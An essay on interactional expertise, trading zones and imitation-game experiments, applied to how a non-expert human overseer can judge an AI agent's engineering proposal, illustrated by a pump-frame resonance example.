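# Interactional Expertise and Trading Zones as Partial Bridges between AI Agents and Their Human Overseers

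## Background: expertise gaps, fluent outsiders and contact languages

Interactional expertise and the trading zone are two ideas from the social study of science about people who must work together without sharing an expertise. Interactional expertise is fluency in the language of a field, gained by talking with its practitioners. A fluent outsider has this fluency but cannot do the field's work. A trading zone is a setting in which groups with different concepts coordinate their work without agreeing on what everything means. Sociologists and historians developed these ideas by studying physicists, engineers and museum collectors. The ideas are also relevant to a newer gap, between an AI agent and its human overseer. The agent carries out multi-step work and may ask a person for a decision, and the overseer must approve, correct or question what the agent proposes to do.

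### A request for approval

Suppose that a water company is building a pumping station and that an AI agent does most of the detailed engineering. The agent asks the project manager to approve mounting the largest pump on a welded steel frame instead of the planned concrete block, which would save money and five weeks. It attaches a stress calculation, which puts the frame at less than half its permitted load, and a test report on a smaller pump of the same make, which ran on such a frame for a month with very little vibration. The project manager trained as an accountant and has run building projects for fifteen years. She has to approve or reject the change, although she cannot do the calculation or design a pump support herself.

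An engineer who works with rotating machinery would probably ask about speed. Every frame has natural frequencies at which it shakes easily, and a machine running at a matching speed can shake it hard, an effect called resonance. If the small pump ran at one fixed speed, but the station's pump will vary its speed with demand, a month of quiet running is evidence about only that one speed. A stress calculation for the pump's weight would not show resonance either.

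The overseer will naturally ask for a longer explanation, and sometimes that will help. But an agent that overlooked the range of speeds may well leave it out of the longer explanation too. Even if the test speed is included, it may appear on page 31, stated accurately between the water temperature and the grade of steel, and the overseer has no experience that would help her pick that line out from sixty others. A paragraph could teach her what resonance is, but it probably couldn't give her a sense of when resonance is worth worrying about.

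Clear writing may even add to the trouble by making readers feel they understand more than they do. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) prints part of an argument from 2000 between the sociologist Harry Collins and Barry Barish, then director of LIGO, the American project to detect gravitational waves with instruments four kilometres long. Barish held that a 40-metre prototype had already reduced noise to the level the big machines needed, and that the extra length would provide the remaining sensitivity. Collins breaks off the transcript there and asks readers who have followed the science so far to try to work out his reply. Those who cannot, he says, are less fluent than he is, however well his explanation has made them feel they understand.

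He then asked whether the prototype had run with "power recycling", an arrangement that the large instruments would need to get enough light. It had not, so he asked whether the new arrangement could bring in noise that the prototype's results did not show. Barish replied, "Of course," but described such noise as "technical", a matter of dull hard work rather than a fundamental obstacle.

In the pump case too, a test in one configuration stands in for performance in another. The transcript is limited as evidence, since Collins is annotating his own performance and the exchange does not settle which man was right about the risk. He had also based his side of the argument on the doubts of a disaffected LIGO scientist. This is perhaps the most useful part of the story, because it shows that a good question was circulating among the people who did the work and that Collins was in a position to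 hear it.

### The ladder of expertise

*Rethinking Expertise* (Collins and Evans, 2007) sets out a "periodic table" of expertises, one row of which ranks five levels. These levels can help describe how much expertise the project manager would need before she could ask about speed.

The lowest rung is beer-mat knowledge, a stock of isolated facts. Physics World's *Spot the physicist*, a review of the book, equates it with what a person needs for a pub quiz. Such facts do not enable anyone to act. A set of reading notes on the book, *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises*, gives the example that knowing how the bishop moves does not make someone a chess player. Our project manager is on this rung if she knows that pumps vibrate. Popular understanding comes next, from serious journalism and popular books. A magazine article on why soldiers break step when they cross a bridge would give her the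 idea of resonance. The same notes restrict this rung to settled science. That includes resonance, but a magazine will not have covered whether resonance threatens this particular frame.

The third rung is primary source knowledge, which a person gains by reading a field's technical literature without talking to its practitioners. It looks a good deal like expertise, but someone who reads real scientific papers can still go badly wrong, and the standard example comes from South Africa. *Primary source knowledge and technical decision-making* (2007) recounts that President Thabo Mbeki read some scientific papers on the toxicity of AZT, a drug against HIV, and then decided to bar its use in the public health sector. INGSA (2017), a network for science advice to governments, cites an estimate that over 300,000 lives may have been lost in about a decade because people lacked adequate care. That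 figure reflects a wider policy, which included denial that HIV causes AIDS, so it does not measure the harm from misreading a few papers.

Collins (2016), in *Studies of Expertise and Experience*, explains why. Professionals ignore some published papers that look exactly like their neighbours in a journal. An outsider cannot tell which ones from the text, because professionals share those judgements in conversation. The ability to judge how seriously to take particular people and papers within a field is called domain discrimination, and reading alone does not seem to supply it. After a week with the vibration literature, the project manager might have found a dozen papers on steel pump frames and no sign that engineers trust only three of them.

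The difference between reading about a field and talking with its specialists is usually explained by tacit knowledge, which people use but have not written down or cannot write down. The three lower rungs require only the tacit knowledge that everyone in a society shares, such as a native language and a general education. Collins and Evans therefore thought "levels of knowledge" described those rungs better than "expertise", according to *The Third Wave of Science Studies*. The two upper rungs require the specialists' own tacit knowledge, which people get by spending time with them. A physicist who worked on radar in the Second World War complained that seminars seldom went into enough detail to mean much, while written reports were "either too detailed or simply unread". His remedy, which Galison quotes in *Trading Zone*, was to have people work side by side in the same group.

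A newcomer in such company learns, among other things, a practice language, which is the way of talking that belongs to a particular practice and that its practitioners keep up to date. Barish's use of "technical" is an example. A technical problem may be a grave one in ordinary English, but Barish meant that work would solve the problem.

Interactional expertise, the fourth rung, is fluency in a practice language. With it, the project manager could follow the machinery engineers' dispute about the frame, tell a serious objection from a fussy one and ask the question about speed herself, but she still could not carry out a vibration analysis. Contributory expertise, the top rung, is the ability to do the work of the field, which the engineer who carries out the analysis has. Collins now holds that every contributory expert also has interactional expertise, because nobody could learn the craft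 without its language. On his account, the fluent outsider differs from an apprentice mainly in never having been given a specialism of her own to practise.

### Contact languages

An overseer who never comes near fluency may still be able to bridge the gap through a trading zone. Peter Galison, a historian of physics, took this idea from anthropologists who study commerce between unlike cultures. Two groups can agree on rules of exchange while disagreeing about what the goods mean, and even about what an exchange is. If they keep trading, they often develop a shared language for it. A pidgin is a contact language with a small vocabulary and simplified grammar. It is used for limited purposes and is nobody's mother tongue. A creole is a pidgin that has grown into a full language, rich enough for children to grow up speaking it. Galison's example is the Motu, in what is now Papua New Guinea,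 who used a simplified form of their own language with trading partners. Police under British colonial rule later adopted and expanded it.

Objects can also help different groups work together. Star and Griesemer (1989), in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, studied a zoology museum in Berkeley whose director depended on professional biologists, amateur collectors, patrons and university administrators, who all wanted somewhat different things from it. They used the term "boundary object" for something that different groups use together but understand differently, such as a map or a specimen. It has to be flexible enough to serve each group's needs and stable enough for all of them to recognise it as the same thing.

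Star and Griesemer list standardised forms as one type of boundary object, and a form might have helped the project manager. Suppose the company's change request had two adjacent boxes, one for the speeds at which the supplier tested the frame and one for the speeds at which the pump will run. She could have seen that the entries did not match and refused to sign, even if she had never heard of resonance. But someone who knew about resonance would have had to include those boxes, and the form would not protect against hazards its designer did not foresee.

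*Trading with the Enemy* (Galison, 2010) describes the understanding in trading zones as thin. An experimenter can use a theorist's result without knowing all the mathematics behind it, and the theorist need not look into the laboratory procedures behind a measurement. They need consensus only in a restricted zone where coordination is good enough. This thin understanding makes cooperation across fields practical, but it is also a danger for an overseer, because it may allow both sides to leave out something she ought to ask about.

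### What the evidence has to settle

The evidence has to show whether an overseer could become fluent in the field where an agent works, and what that fluency would let her judge. It is easy to mistake a good answer to one question for an answer to the other.

The main worry about whether a project manager could become fluent in the trades she oversees is the time and effort it would take. Collins, who became fluent by spending years among gravitational-wave physicists, calls the process long and hard. A manager who signs off work in drainage, wiring and rotating machinery is not going to spend years with each trade.

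Collins and Evans hold that someone who has learned a field only through its language can understand it as well as practitioners do for the purpose of making technical judgements. But they define that understanding as the kind that conversation or question-and-answer can test. Such a test could show that someone talks like a machinery engineer, but their ability to catch a bad pump frame would need separate evidence.

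A reviewer of the 2007 book for American Scientist (2008) thought the idea of interactional expertise was promising, but objected that it gave a juror, official or patient no way to tell which fields were relevant to a decision, which experts to trust, or how much fluency would be enough. The reviewer's example was the litigation over Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness that plaintiffs blamed for birth defects. Judges had to decide whether epidemiology, animal experiments, structural chemistry and the pooled analysis of earlier studies all deserved a hearing. A judge fluent in one of these would not have known from that how to rank the four. The pump example has a smaller version of the same problem, since the weak point might be the soil under the frame, and an overseer who had spent two years with vibration engineers would be a beginner on that subject.

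What the overseer is judging also matters. She might judge the answer (that the frame is safe), the argument for it (the stress calculation and the month-long test), or the trustworthiness of the source (the agent and the people and papers it relied on).

People who cannot follow an argument can sometimes still check its answer. Galison describes mathematicians and string theorists who, around 1990, could not understand each other's methods but had calculated the same quantity and got different numbers. The mathematicians then found an error in their computer program, and the numbers agreed. The comparison worked because there was a second, independent answer. The project manager has only one. She could pay another firm for a second. She could also install the frame and test it by running the pump through its whole range of speeds, but by then a mistake would be expensive.

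Fluent outsiders seem well suited to questioning arguments. Collins did no calculation when he questioned Barish. He noticed that the step from the prototype to the full-size machine rested on an assumption, and he got Barish to concede part of the point. But a fluent outsider might well miss an arithmetic error in the stress calculation.

When people can't follow an argument, they fall back on judging its source, and they often do it badly. Physics World describes trials in which each side's scientific witnesses call the other side's hired guns and the jury has to guess. The table in *Rethinking Expertise* includes credentials, track record and experience as outward signs of an expert. The reading notes on *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* rank experience as the best of the three, though no guarantee of competence. Collins gives little importance to any of them and puts more weight on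 general social knowledge about whom to trust, such as knowing that questions about stars should go to astronomers and not to astrologers. None of this transfers neatly to an AI agent. The project manager can and should check how many of the agent's earlier proposals held up, but if they were all for pipe brackets and stairways, she learns very little from them about how far to trust its proposal for a frame with a large pump running on top.

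## The theoretical case that a field's language can be learned without its practice

Collins and Evans argue that the project manager could learn to talk sensibly about pump supports through conversation alone. If she had to design them first, she would have to become an engineer, and interactional expertise would be no use to her. Collins and Evans support their claim with thought experiments and, more convincingly, with an observation about how specialists manage to work together.

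### The separation principle

The argument begins with the philosopher Peter Winch, who drew on Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work and argued in 1958 that a community's concepts and actions are two aspects of the same thing. Collins retells Winch's example of the germ in *Interactional Imogen* (2020). If surgeons said they believed in germs but kept operating in dirty, bloodied waistcoats, the word "germ" would lose its meaning. And without the concept of a germ, their long scrubbing before an operation would look like a pointless ritual.

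That is true of surgeons as a group. But most people understand why a surgeon scrubs, though very few have ever done it, because they grew up among people who talk about germs as a matter of course. Collins and Evans therefore argue that while a community needs both talk and practice to form and sustain its understanding of the world, an individual can acquire that understanding from talk alone, as long as others continue the practice. They call this the separation principle, and Collins acknowledges that it departs from Winch and Wittgenstein.

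Collins first published the idea in 1996, in a review of a book by Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who argued that computers could not be intelligent because they had no bodies. Wittgenstein had remarked that if a lion could speak, we would not understand it. Dreyfus attributed this to the lion's body and way of life. Its knees don't bend as ours do, so it would not share our concept of a chair. Collins replied that a talking lion would baffle us because nearly all its acquaintances had lions' bodies and interests. A cub that could converse and grew up in human society would learn to talk about chairs as the people around it did, even though its legs were different.

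The lion example only illustrates the principle, since lions can't talk. Madeleine was supposed to be a real case. The neurologist Oliver Sacks described her in 1985 as blind and severely disabled from birth but completely fluent in spoken language. Douglas Lenat, an AI researcher, cited her against Dreyfus, and Collins sided with Lenat on this point. But Collins and Evans warn that Sacks's account is not a reliable source for this purpose, because he wrote it for a different one. He was presumably not trying to measure how much of her understanding came from talk.

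Ordinary technical work provides a better argument. In gravitational-wave physics, each specialist practises one craft, or perhaps two, yet all of them have to fit their work together. They can't learn each other's jobs, so Collins concludes that they coordinate through a shared practice language. In his view, no single activity is the field's practice. Each specialist lacks most of the field's crafts, which is why Collins puts an outsider fluent in the language so close to an apprentice.

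*A thousand words is worth a picture* (Collins and Evans, 2016) gives a small example of how such talk works. TAMA, a gravitational-wave detector in Tokyo, suffered from unexplained noise, and many people blamed stray light reflecting off the inside of the tube that carried its beam. Collins's host there told him this was wrong, because knocking or shaking the tube had no effect on the output. Later, Gary Sanders, the project manager of LIGO, repeated the stray-light explanation to Collins, and Collins talked him out of it by describing the shaken tube. Sanders had not shaken the tube himself, and Collins cannot remember whether he ever did.

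So physical evidence can change an expert's mind even if they have only heard about it. The example shows less about what an outsider can understand, since Sanders was running his own detector project. In Collins's account, every specialist has at least one craft, and having one may allow a person to understand talk about the others. The philosopher Evan Selinger similarly suggested that people can extrapolate from one kind of activity to another. Collins objects that if extrapolation had no limits, practising anything would enable you to understand everything. This rules out unlimited extrapolation but not a limited kind, in which some welding experience would help a person follow an argument about steel frames but not one about tax.

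### The strong interactional hypothesis

The separation principle does not specify how well an individual can come to understand a field. Collins and Evans address this with their strong interactional hypothesis: in principle, someone with only interactional expertise can become so fluent in a field's language that no test involving language alone could distinguish them from a full contributory expert.

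The hypothesis concerns how the best possible fluent outsider, after unlimited immersion, would perform on tests of language. Collins agrees that nobody learns to ride a bicycle or play the violin by talking about it, but by language he means much more than facts and vocabulary. *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge* (Collins, 2004) places the ability to converse expertly between knowing a set of propositions and having a bodily skill. Collins treats speaking as a practice that people become good at by doing it among fluent speakers. Much of what they learn about the work comes from how those speakers phrase things and what they leave unsaid, rather than from explanations.

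An overseer would most like to know whether a fluent person's judgements are as good as a practitioner's. Collins tests this with the imitation game, in which a judge questions a real member of a group and a pretender and tries to tell them apart. If the judge can't do so from their answers, Collins counts the pretender's judgements as the same as the member's. But a pretender who had picked up the group's blind spots along with its good sense would also pass, so the test can't show that the shared judgement is correct.

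Collins and Evans offer the hypothesis as a "bold conjecture", the philosopher Karl Popper's term for a risky claim that invites attempts to refute it. The hypothesis is hard to refute and just as hard to prove. If an outsider fails a test, a defender can always reply that the outsider hadn't spent enough time with the practitioners, and the critic would have to show that the outsider had every opportunity to learn. If an outsider passes, a critic can reply that the outsider must have learned something by watching or joining in, and ten years of fieldwork at laboratories will certainly include some watching.

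People who cannot do or perceive something provide the closest thing to a clean test of whether its language can be learned without practice. Collins and Evans did not really believe their own hypothesis that it can, so in 2007 they ran imitation games with blind people to find out where it failed. They were surprised that it didn't. They have since conceded that the hypothesis needs some modification, because certain congenital conditions affect early brain development.

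### Whether understanding needs a body

Dreyfus never accepted that anyone could understand a practice without being accomplished at it. By Collins's account, this committed him to the view that a sports coach must have played at the highest level to be any good. Collins thinks this is plainly false. He adds that no two people have the same practical experience, so if understanding required having had the same experience, nobody would understand anybody else.

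In *Interactional expertise and embodiment*, a four-part exchange (Selinger, Dreyfus and Collins, 2007), Selinger challenged Collins to show how an entity without a body could become fluent in any language at all. Collins conceded that his evidence showed less about the irrelevance of the body than he had thought. But he maintained that the body Selinger's argument required was a "vestigial thing", and that researchers would do better to find out whether and how the ability to join in a society's talk declines as the body becomes more minimal. In *Response to Selinger on Dreyfus*, Collins (2008) suggested that the whole debate might come down to how much body a learner needs to become part of a society.

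By 2020 Collins had conceded more. Cats and dogs grow up in human homes, in social conditions as good as those of many babies, yet none has come close to holding a conversation. They lack the right kind of brain, and a species' brain evolves along with its body. Collins therefore now calls his talking lion "fanciful". Madeleine's case is also weaker evidence about computers than he and Lenat had supposed, because she inherited a brain that had evolved in a species of walking, grasping, talking animals. She also had a sense of up and down, movement and gravity, and Collins leaves open whether a learner needs those. He still holds that a person with a human brain can understand a practice that their own body cannot perform.

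Only that surviving claim matters for a human overseer. The project manager has a human brain and body and learned to speak long ago, so Selinger's challenge does not affect her. His argument and Collins's concessions matter much more for machines. Whether language models share the experts' conversation must be tested separately.

Talk may still leave something out. Collins doubts that it could enable anyone to imagine what it is like to give birth or suffer torture. He defines understanding as whatever the imitation game can detect, which sidesteps the question of whether a person can "really" understand such things without having gone through them. The loss is probably small with pump frames, but an engineer who has felt a badly mounted machine shake the floor may start to worry sooner than someone who has only heard the story.

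### Watching and doing

Rodrigo Ribeiro, who wrote his doctorate under Collins and Evans and later spent a year with Dreyfus, used evidence from the training of novices to argue that practice matters. He distinguished learning from talk alone, learning from talk while seeing the work (which he calls "physical contiguity") and learning by doing the work. In a 2016 critique, he and his co-author Lima held that the type of immersion determines what a person understands. They also pointed out that nobody had produced an example of interactional expertise that came from talk alone.

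Collins and Evans reply that this confuses what is efficient with what is necessary. Trainees told Ribeiro that visiting their future workplace had helped them. It probably had, but nobody had checked whether a longer, more intensive course of conversation would have helped as much. Collins and Evans also cite their work with blind people, who can't have learned by watching.

They also ask what seeing the work is supposed to contribute. A visitor to a gravitational-wave detector sees miles of concrete cover, a fat tube in yellow insulation and a control room full of displays he cannot interpret. Francis Halzen, the director of IceCube, a neutrino detector in a cubic kilometre of ice at the South Pole, had never been to the South Pole. This is a weaker example than Collins had hoped, because Halzen told him he had often visited the laboratory near his university where engineers built the components.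 But Halzen said he went there to talk to the engineers, not because he needed to be near the apparatus. In an early study of laser builders, Collins also found that scientists who felt obliged to let competitors see their working lasers were very careful about what they said.

Ribeiro and Lima also point out that Madeleine was a daughter and a friend, could feel hungry and ask for food, and took part in other people's lives by listening and giving her opinion. Collins and Evans accept for the sake of argument that she had far more than a minimal body, and that their own use of her case to argue otherwise was flawed. They then ask where her understanding of those other lives came from, if not from conversation.

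The reply seems logically right, but it gives an overseer little practical help. She has a few months at best and needs to learn as much as possible in that time. The two sides hardly disagree about how to do that. Collins thinks that seeing the work and trying a little of it almost certainly makes learning quicker, and he says that a fieldworker who had the chance to join in would be a fool not to. The project manager should attend a vibration test with the people who run it, if only because that is where they talk.

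### How much fluency is enough

Critics have also taken opposing views on who should count as having interactional expertise. In *On interactional expertise*, Selinger and Mix (2004) thought that Collins had drawn the category too broadly because it treated activists, sociologists, critics, journalists and some science administrators as equivalent in what they know. They feared this would undermine a more rigorous version of the concept. They also thought that such people might have special skills, such as translating between communities. Collins and Evans regard studying those skills as reasonable but separate from the basic idea. For example, an activist and a journalist might speak a field's language equally well but use it differently.

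Plaisance and Kennedy (2014), in *A Pluralistic Approach to Interactional Expertise*, thought that the concept had become too narrow. They wanted it to help decide who should be involved in research and technical decisions, and they preferred Collins and Evans's looser 2002 definition, roughly the ability to "interact interestingly" with the experts. They argued that if outsiders have to sound like experts, the concept may exclude people it could have brought in. CoLab's *Interactional Expertise*, a summary by Plaisance's research group, adds that failing to sound like a traditional expert can be an asset in creating more objective knowledge. For example, if a man who runs the pumps at a neighbouring station noticed that the big ones howl at half speed, the project manager would want to hear from him even though he would never pass as a vibration engineer.

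Collins and Evans read Goddiksen, another critic writing in 2014, as lowering the standard for interactional expertise in a different way, by letting ordinary classroom education count. Reyes-Galindo and Duarte's *Bringing tacit knowledge back to contributory and interactional expertise* defended the original concept, and Collins and Evans credit it with showing that Goddiksen had left out the researchers' tacit knowledge. They say that students in a classroom gain expertise in science as it is taught, not in research at the frontier.

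Collins and Evans fear that such changes would produce "interactional expertise lite", a label people could use to claim a say in technical debates without anyone establishing their expertise. Their test case is the controversy over the MMR vaccine. Some parents saw their children develop symptoms of autism shortly after vaccination. Their experience was vivid, their stake was enormous, and many came to believe they understood the science, but none of this enabled them to judge whether the vaccine was the cause. Collins and Evans therefore reject as too loose any definition that counts such parents as technical experts on that question.

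They propose some checks for anyone who claims to be fluent. Could the person pass an imitation game, or at least an imaginary one under ideal conditions, and if not, would the likely mistakes matter? How long has the person spent in conversation with the core specialists? Does the definition in use exclude anyone? Does the person have domain discrimination? Someone fluent in gravitational-wave physics would know, for instance, that the specialists ignored a 1996 paper in which the physicist Joseph Weber linked his claimed detections of gravitational waves to bursts of gamma rays.

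Much of this dispute arises because Plaisance and Kennedy are asking who should be heard, while Collins and Evans are asking who can speak the field's language. Collins and Evans agree that some decisions should involve more people without formal credentials, but they think such people usually bring a contributory expertise of their own, as the man from the neighbouring station does. He is an expert on running pumps, so there is no need to call him half-fluent in vibration engineering.

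The chapter *Developing a theoretical scaffolding for interactional competence* suggests a separate category for humanities scholars who work alongside laboratory scientists. These scholars aim to learn enough to ask questions that prompt reflection on ethics and society, without trying to become fluent. Something like this may be all that the overseer of a dozen trades can manage. But the MMR case suggests that people at this level may have no way of telling how much they are missing.

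Even fluency in a field's language does not settle who should decide. After arguing with Barish about noise in LIGO, Collins wrote that the decision still belonged to Barish, who had to act on his judgement and answer for it, whereas Collins's own opinion had no practical consequences. He suggested that the doubts of fluent outsiders might deserve more weight in matters of public safety, and imagined a world in which gravitational waves caused cancer in people who lived near power lines. An overseer has Barish's responsibility but, at best, Collins's understanding, so she fits neither role very well.

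### Why fluency depends on practitioners

Collins and Evans describe interactional expertise on its own as parasitic. An outsider's command of a practice language would fade or become distorted without regular contact with the talk of people who do the work. This follows from the separation principle, since an individual can do without the practice only because others keep it up. A group of fluent outsiders could discuss pump frames for years without discovering that a new type of mounting tended to crack in cold weather, and they would go on recommending it to each other.

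Goddiksen disputes the claim. Collins and Evans find the challenge unconvincing but accept that their own idea still needs testing, and they do not estimate how quickly fluency would fade. They do discuss two eminent scientists, Peter Duesberg and Kary Mullis, whose knowledge of the work itself had gone out of date. Both contributed to Mbeki's decision to withhold antiretroviral drugs from pregnant women, and Collins and Evans argue that such outdated expertise did not entitle either scientist to a say.

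The parasitism claim also limits what a newcomer can learn. Some of the conditions Collins lists are personal, such as ability and perseverance. He tried immersing himself in the conversation of amorphous semiconductor theory as well, but failed to become fluent. Other conditions depend on the practitioners. Criminal gangs, certain cults and the very rich have a practice language but won't let outsiders spend time in their company. Collins suggests that front-line combat may lack a practice language to learn, because soldiers seem reluctant to describe the worst of it to people who were not there. He describes much of the other talk about war as jingoistic, a fake discourse that misleads young people into volunteering, and someone could become fluent in it while knowing almost nothing about combat.

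A learner therefore needs practitioners who talk, and whose talk reflects what they do. The project manager can learn from such people while her company employs engineers who test machines, argue about the results and let her listen. If agents took over the testing and the calculations, and the engineers only read summaries, people might talk about pump frames as much as before, but less and less of that talk would come from anyone who had watched one fail.

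## Imitation games: whether fluent outsiders can pass, and whether they can mark

Collins and Evans use the imitation game to test whether someone who knows a field's language but has never practised it can pass for a practitioner. The game mostly measures how well people answer questions, but the project manager's job is closer to marking, because she has to decide whether the agent's answer is good enough. A small experiment that Collins ran in 2015 covered both skills, and its results on marking are more useful to an overseer.

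### How the game works

Three people take part in an imitation game. The judge and the non-pretender belong to the group whose expertise is in question, and the pretender does not. They sit apart and communicate by text. The judge makes up questions and sends each one to both of the others. The non-pretender answers naturally, while the pretender answers as if they belonged to the group. The judge then decides which is which, rates their own confidence and gives reasons. Judges typically ask six to eight questions, according to *The Modified Imitation Game* (Arsal, Suss and colleagues, 2021).

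To test the project manager this way, a vibration engineer might ask her and another engineer what they would want to know before putting a second-hand pump on an existing frame. The other engineer would probably answer in three lines, and to pass, the project manager would need to know which three things engineers bother to mention.

A single round is weak evidence, because a judge who can't tell the pretender from the genuine player still has an even chance of guessing right. Experimenters therefore run many rounds and measure how often the judges succeed. They also run the game in two directions. With colour blindness, for example, colour-perceiving judges try to spot a colour-blind person who is pretending to see colour. Collins and Evans expect these judges to do no better than guessing, so they call this the chance condition. In the identify condition, colour-blind judges try to spot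 a person with normal colour vision who is pretending to be colour-blind, and Collins and Evans expect them to succeed. Success would show that written answers can give a pretender away.

A pass is still harder to interpret than a failure. The judge may fail to identify the pretender because the pretender is good, the questions are poor, or the non-pretender gives odd answers. Collins and Evans at first explained their results by what the pretenders knew, but they now accept that all three players affect the result.

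The choice of judge mattered in imitation games even before Turing's 1950 paper. In a 1948 chess version, Turing specified a "rather poor" player as the judge. *Turing's First Imitation Game* (2026) treats the judge's perception as part of what such a game evaluates, so some judges are more suitable than others.

### Colour, pitch and sight

In an interview on the business blog Anecdote, Collins explains that he and Evans began with colour-blind people because the colour-blind have spent their whole lives among people who talk about colour. If talk is enough, they should pass as people who see colour normally, and he reports that they did.

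Perfect pitch, the ability to name a note without hearing another for reference, provided a useful contrast because few people have it and most others have spent little time hearing those who do discuss what it is like. People without perfect pitch should therefore be easy to catch when they pretend to have it. In *Experiments with interactional expertise*, Collins, Evans and colleagues (2006) report that, as they had hoped, people with long exposure to a group's language performed as well in conversation as full members, and judges could tell both groups from people without that exposure.

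The games with blind people followed the same design. Blind pretenders did much better at passing as sighted than sighted pretenders did at passing as blind. Collins and Evans attribute the difference to how much each group hears the other talk. A person blind from birth grows up among people who say "look both ways" and "I didn't see you there", and has to make sense of such talk every day. Most sighted people seldom talk with blind people, and hardly ever about how they get around.

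The project manager could be in either position. If she is the one accountant in an office full of engineers, she hears them talk all day. If she works among other managers and meets engineering mainly through an agent's proposals, she is more like a sighted person who has met two or three blind people.

Ribeiro and Lima offered another explanation based on the judges. Colour-blind people know that others wrongly think they read traffic lights by position. A colour-blind judge can therefore ask about traffic lights and catch a pretender who gives that answer. A judge with normal colour vision has never needed to think about what is distinctive about it, and may not come up with nearly as good a question.

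Collins and Evans reply that knowing what the majority wrongly believes is itself interactional expertise, because the colour-blind judge learned it by talking to the majority. They add that colour-blind pretenders still have to produce plausible answers. Both points seem right, but poor questions from majority judges would also make minority pretenders look more fluent than they are. We can't tell from the results of these games how much of the pretenders' success comes from poor questions.

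An experiment that did not use the imitation game gives more direct evidence that talk can teach something about colour. *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) describes a study by Judy Kim and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University with 20 people blind from birth and 19 sighted people. The researchers concluded that the blind participants had gained a rich understanding of colour through language alone, beyond facts such as the colour of bananas.

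### A less favourable result

Arsal and colleagues ran the most informative independent test. They fixed the question so that the results would not depend on each judge's skill at questioning. Eight sighted people and eight blind people with little or no experience of seeing imagined arriving at a junction with traffic lights and said aloud what they would do to cross. Each did this once as themselves and once pretending to belong to the other group. Different people then read or listened to the 32 accounts one at a time and judged whether each was genuine.

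The judges were 46 blind people, 136 sighted people who seldom met anyone blind, and 39 sighted orientation-and-mobility specialists. The specialists work in the education and rehabilitation of blind people and had 13 years' experience on average. A statistic called d′ ("d-prime") measures how well each group distinguished genuine accounts from imitations. It is zero for guessing and rises as judges get better.

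| Judges | Telling blind people from sighted pretenders (d′) | Telling sighted people from blind pretenders (d′) |
|---|---|---|
| Blind people | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Mobility specialists | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Other sighted people | 0.44 | 0.67 |

An unbiased judge with a d′ of 0.94 would be right about 68% of the time, and one with a d′ of 0.44 about 59%. Every value in the table except 0.24 is reliably above chance.

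Blind judges caught the sighted people pretending to be blind, as Collins and Evans would predict. But sighted judges also caught the blind people pretending to be sighted, whom Collins and Evans would expect to pass. Only the blind judges could not tell the blind pretenders from sighted people. Arsal and colleagues suggest that Dreyfus may have been partly right about bodies, since a sighted person can get some idea of blindness by closing their eyes, but someone who has never seen has no similar way to get an idea of sight.

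Length may have exposed the sighted pretenders, because their accounts averaged 184 words, while those of the genuinely blind participants averaged 338. Length does not explain how sighted judges identified the blind pretenders, whose accounts were nearly as long as those of the genuinely sighted participants (77 words against 85).

The task differed from the original game, so this is not quite a failed replication. In the original, the judge's question sets the topic, but here the pretender had to decide what a sighted person would think worth mentioning at a crossing, which may be harder. The judges also could not follow up a suspicious answer. Finally, the blind participants always gave their genuine account first, while the sighted participants always pretended first, which could have affected the results.

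Arsal and colleagues also point out a weakness in the earlier games with blind people. Some participants played several roles, but the analysis treated each result as independent. Someone who had just answered questions as a non-pretender could use what they had learned when they became the judge.

The mobility specialists are the closest in this study to human overseers, because they work closely with people who have an expertise they lack, and the experiment asked them to mark rather than to pretend. Their score of 0.68 was about halfway between the 0.44 of ordinary sighted people and the blind judges' score. Their improvement over the sighted people was fairly close to significant, but did not reach it (p = 0.076). Years of professional contact may well have helped them somewhat, but did not give them a clear advantage over students who hardly knew any blind people. That should worry anyone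 who expects an overseer to learn sound judgement simply by working alongside experts.

A study of midwifery also counts against the strong interactional hypothesis. In *The midwife case*, Schilhab, Fridgeirsdottir and Allerup (2010) used imitation games to explore how bodily experience relates to the way people talk. They concluded that personal experience "somehow" makes a difference to language and that practitioners can notice the difference. This suggests that the talk of people with and without an experience is not always interchangeable, though it does not mean that inexperienced people's judgements are worse.

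### Larger games

Small imitation games give noisy results. In the late 1980s Collins tried and failed to show that women were better than men at spotting men who pretended to be women. Collins and Evans now describe those early games as inefficient, and with a better design they found that judges of both sexes could spot pretenders more often than by chance. We should therefore be cautious about any early game in which judges failed to spot the pretender, since the design may have hidden a real difference.

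From 2011 to 2016, the European Research Council funded much larger games with a grant of about €2.26 million. Cardiff University's *The Imitation Game* (2016) lists partner universities in cities including Palermo, Wroclaw and Uppsala. Early on, the researchers wanted to find out how many rounds a game needed to produce a similar identification ratio, the project's measure of how well judges spot pretenders, when repeated in the same place.

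The games covered subjects such as sexuality and religion. Times Higher Education's *Imitation of life* gives the example of testing how well straight people understand what it means to be gay, and whether that understanding varies with age, class or location.

These games compare groups. Collins and Evans point out that a group's pass rate doesn't show what any one member can do, so even a very large game could not show whether a particular project manager understands pump frames. *Who are you?* (2026) describes a game about individuals, in which members of a group impersonate one another in a text chat while a third member questions them, with $10 at stake in each round. Success shows that a player knows a colleague well, which is different from knowing the colleague's field.

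### A sociologist among physicists

The best-known test of an individual is one that Collins took himself, which he describes in *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2017). A gravitational-wave physicist set seven technical questions, which Collins and a second physicist in the field answered by email. Nine more gravitational-wave physicists then read both sets of answers, knowing that one set was Collins's. Seven said they could not tell which, and two took Collins for the physicist. *Nature* reported this in 2006 under the headline "Sociologist fools physics judges". Collins objects to any suggestion of a hoax because he thinks the result showed that he understood the subject.

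The result is impressive, but it rests on less evidence than nine judges might suggest. All nine read the same exchange between one outsider and one physicist, so a lucky choice of questions or careless answers from the physicist would have affected every verdict. The two judges who did choose add very little evidence, since two people guessing at random would both be wrong a quarter of the time.

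Collins and Evans acknowledge that the organisers also made the game easier. They banned mathematical and algebraic questions, as well as personal ones, such as who had supervised the player's doctorate or what he wore. They edited the answers to remove obvious signs of style and told the judges to concentrate on substance. Removing the personal clues seems fair, because they would have exposed Collins without testing his grasp of physics.

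The ban on mathematics is more controversial. Collins and Evans defend it by arguing that physicists aren't doing mathematics when they talk in meetings, referee papers or judge grant proposals. The reviewer for Physics World asked an experimental gravitational-wave physicist, who told him that mathematics was central to his work. The reviewer also argued that a physicist from another field would referee a gravitational-wave paper better than a sociologist who could pass the imitation game, because experience of doing physics would count for more than a qualitative sense of what specialists thought important.

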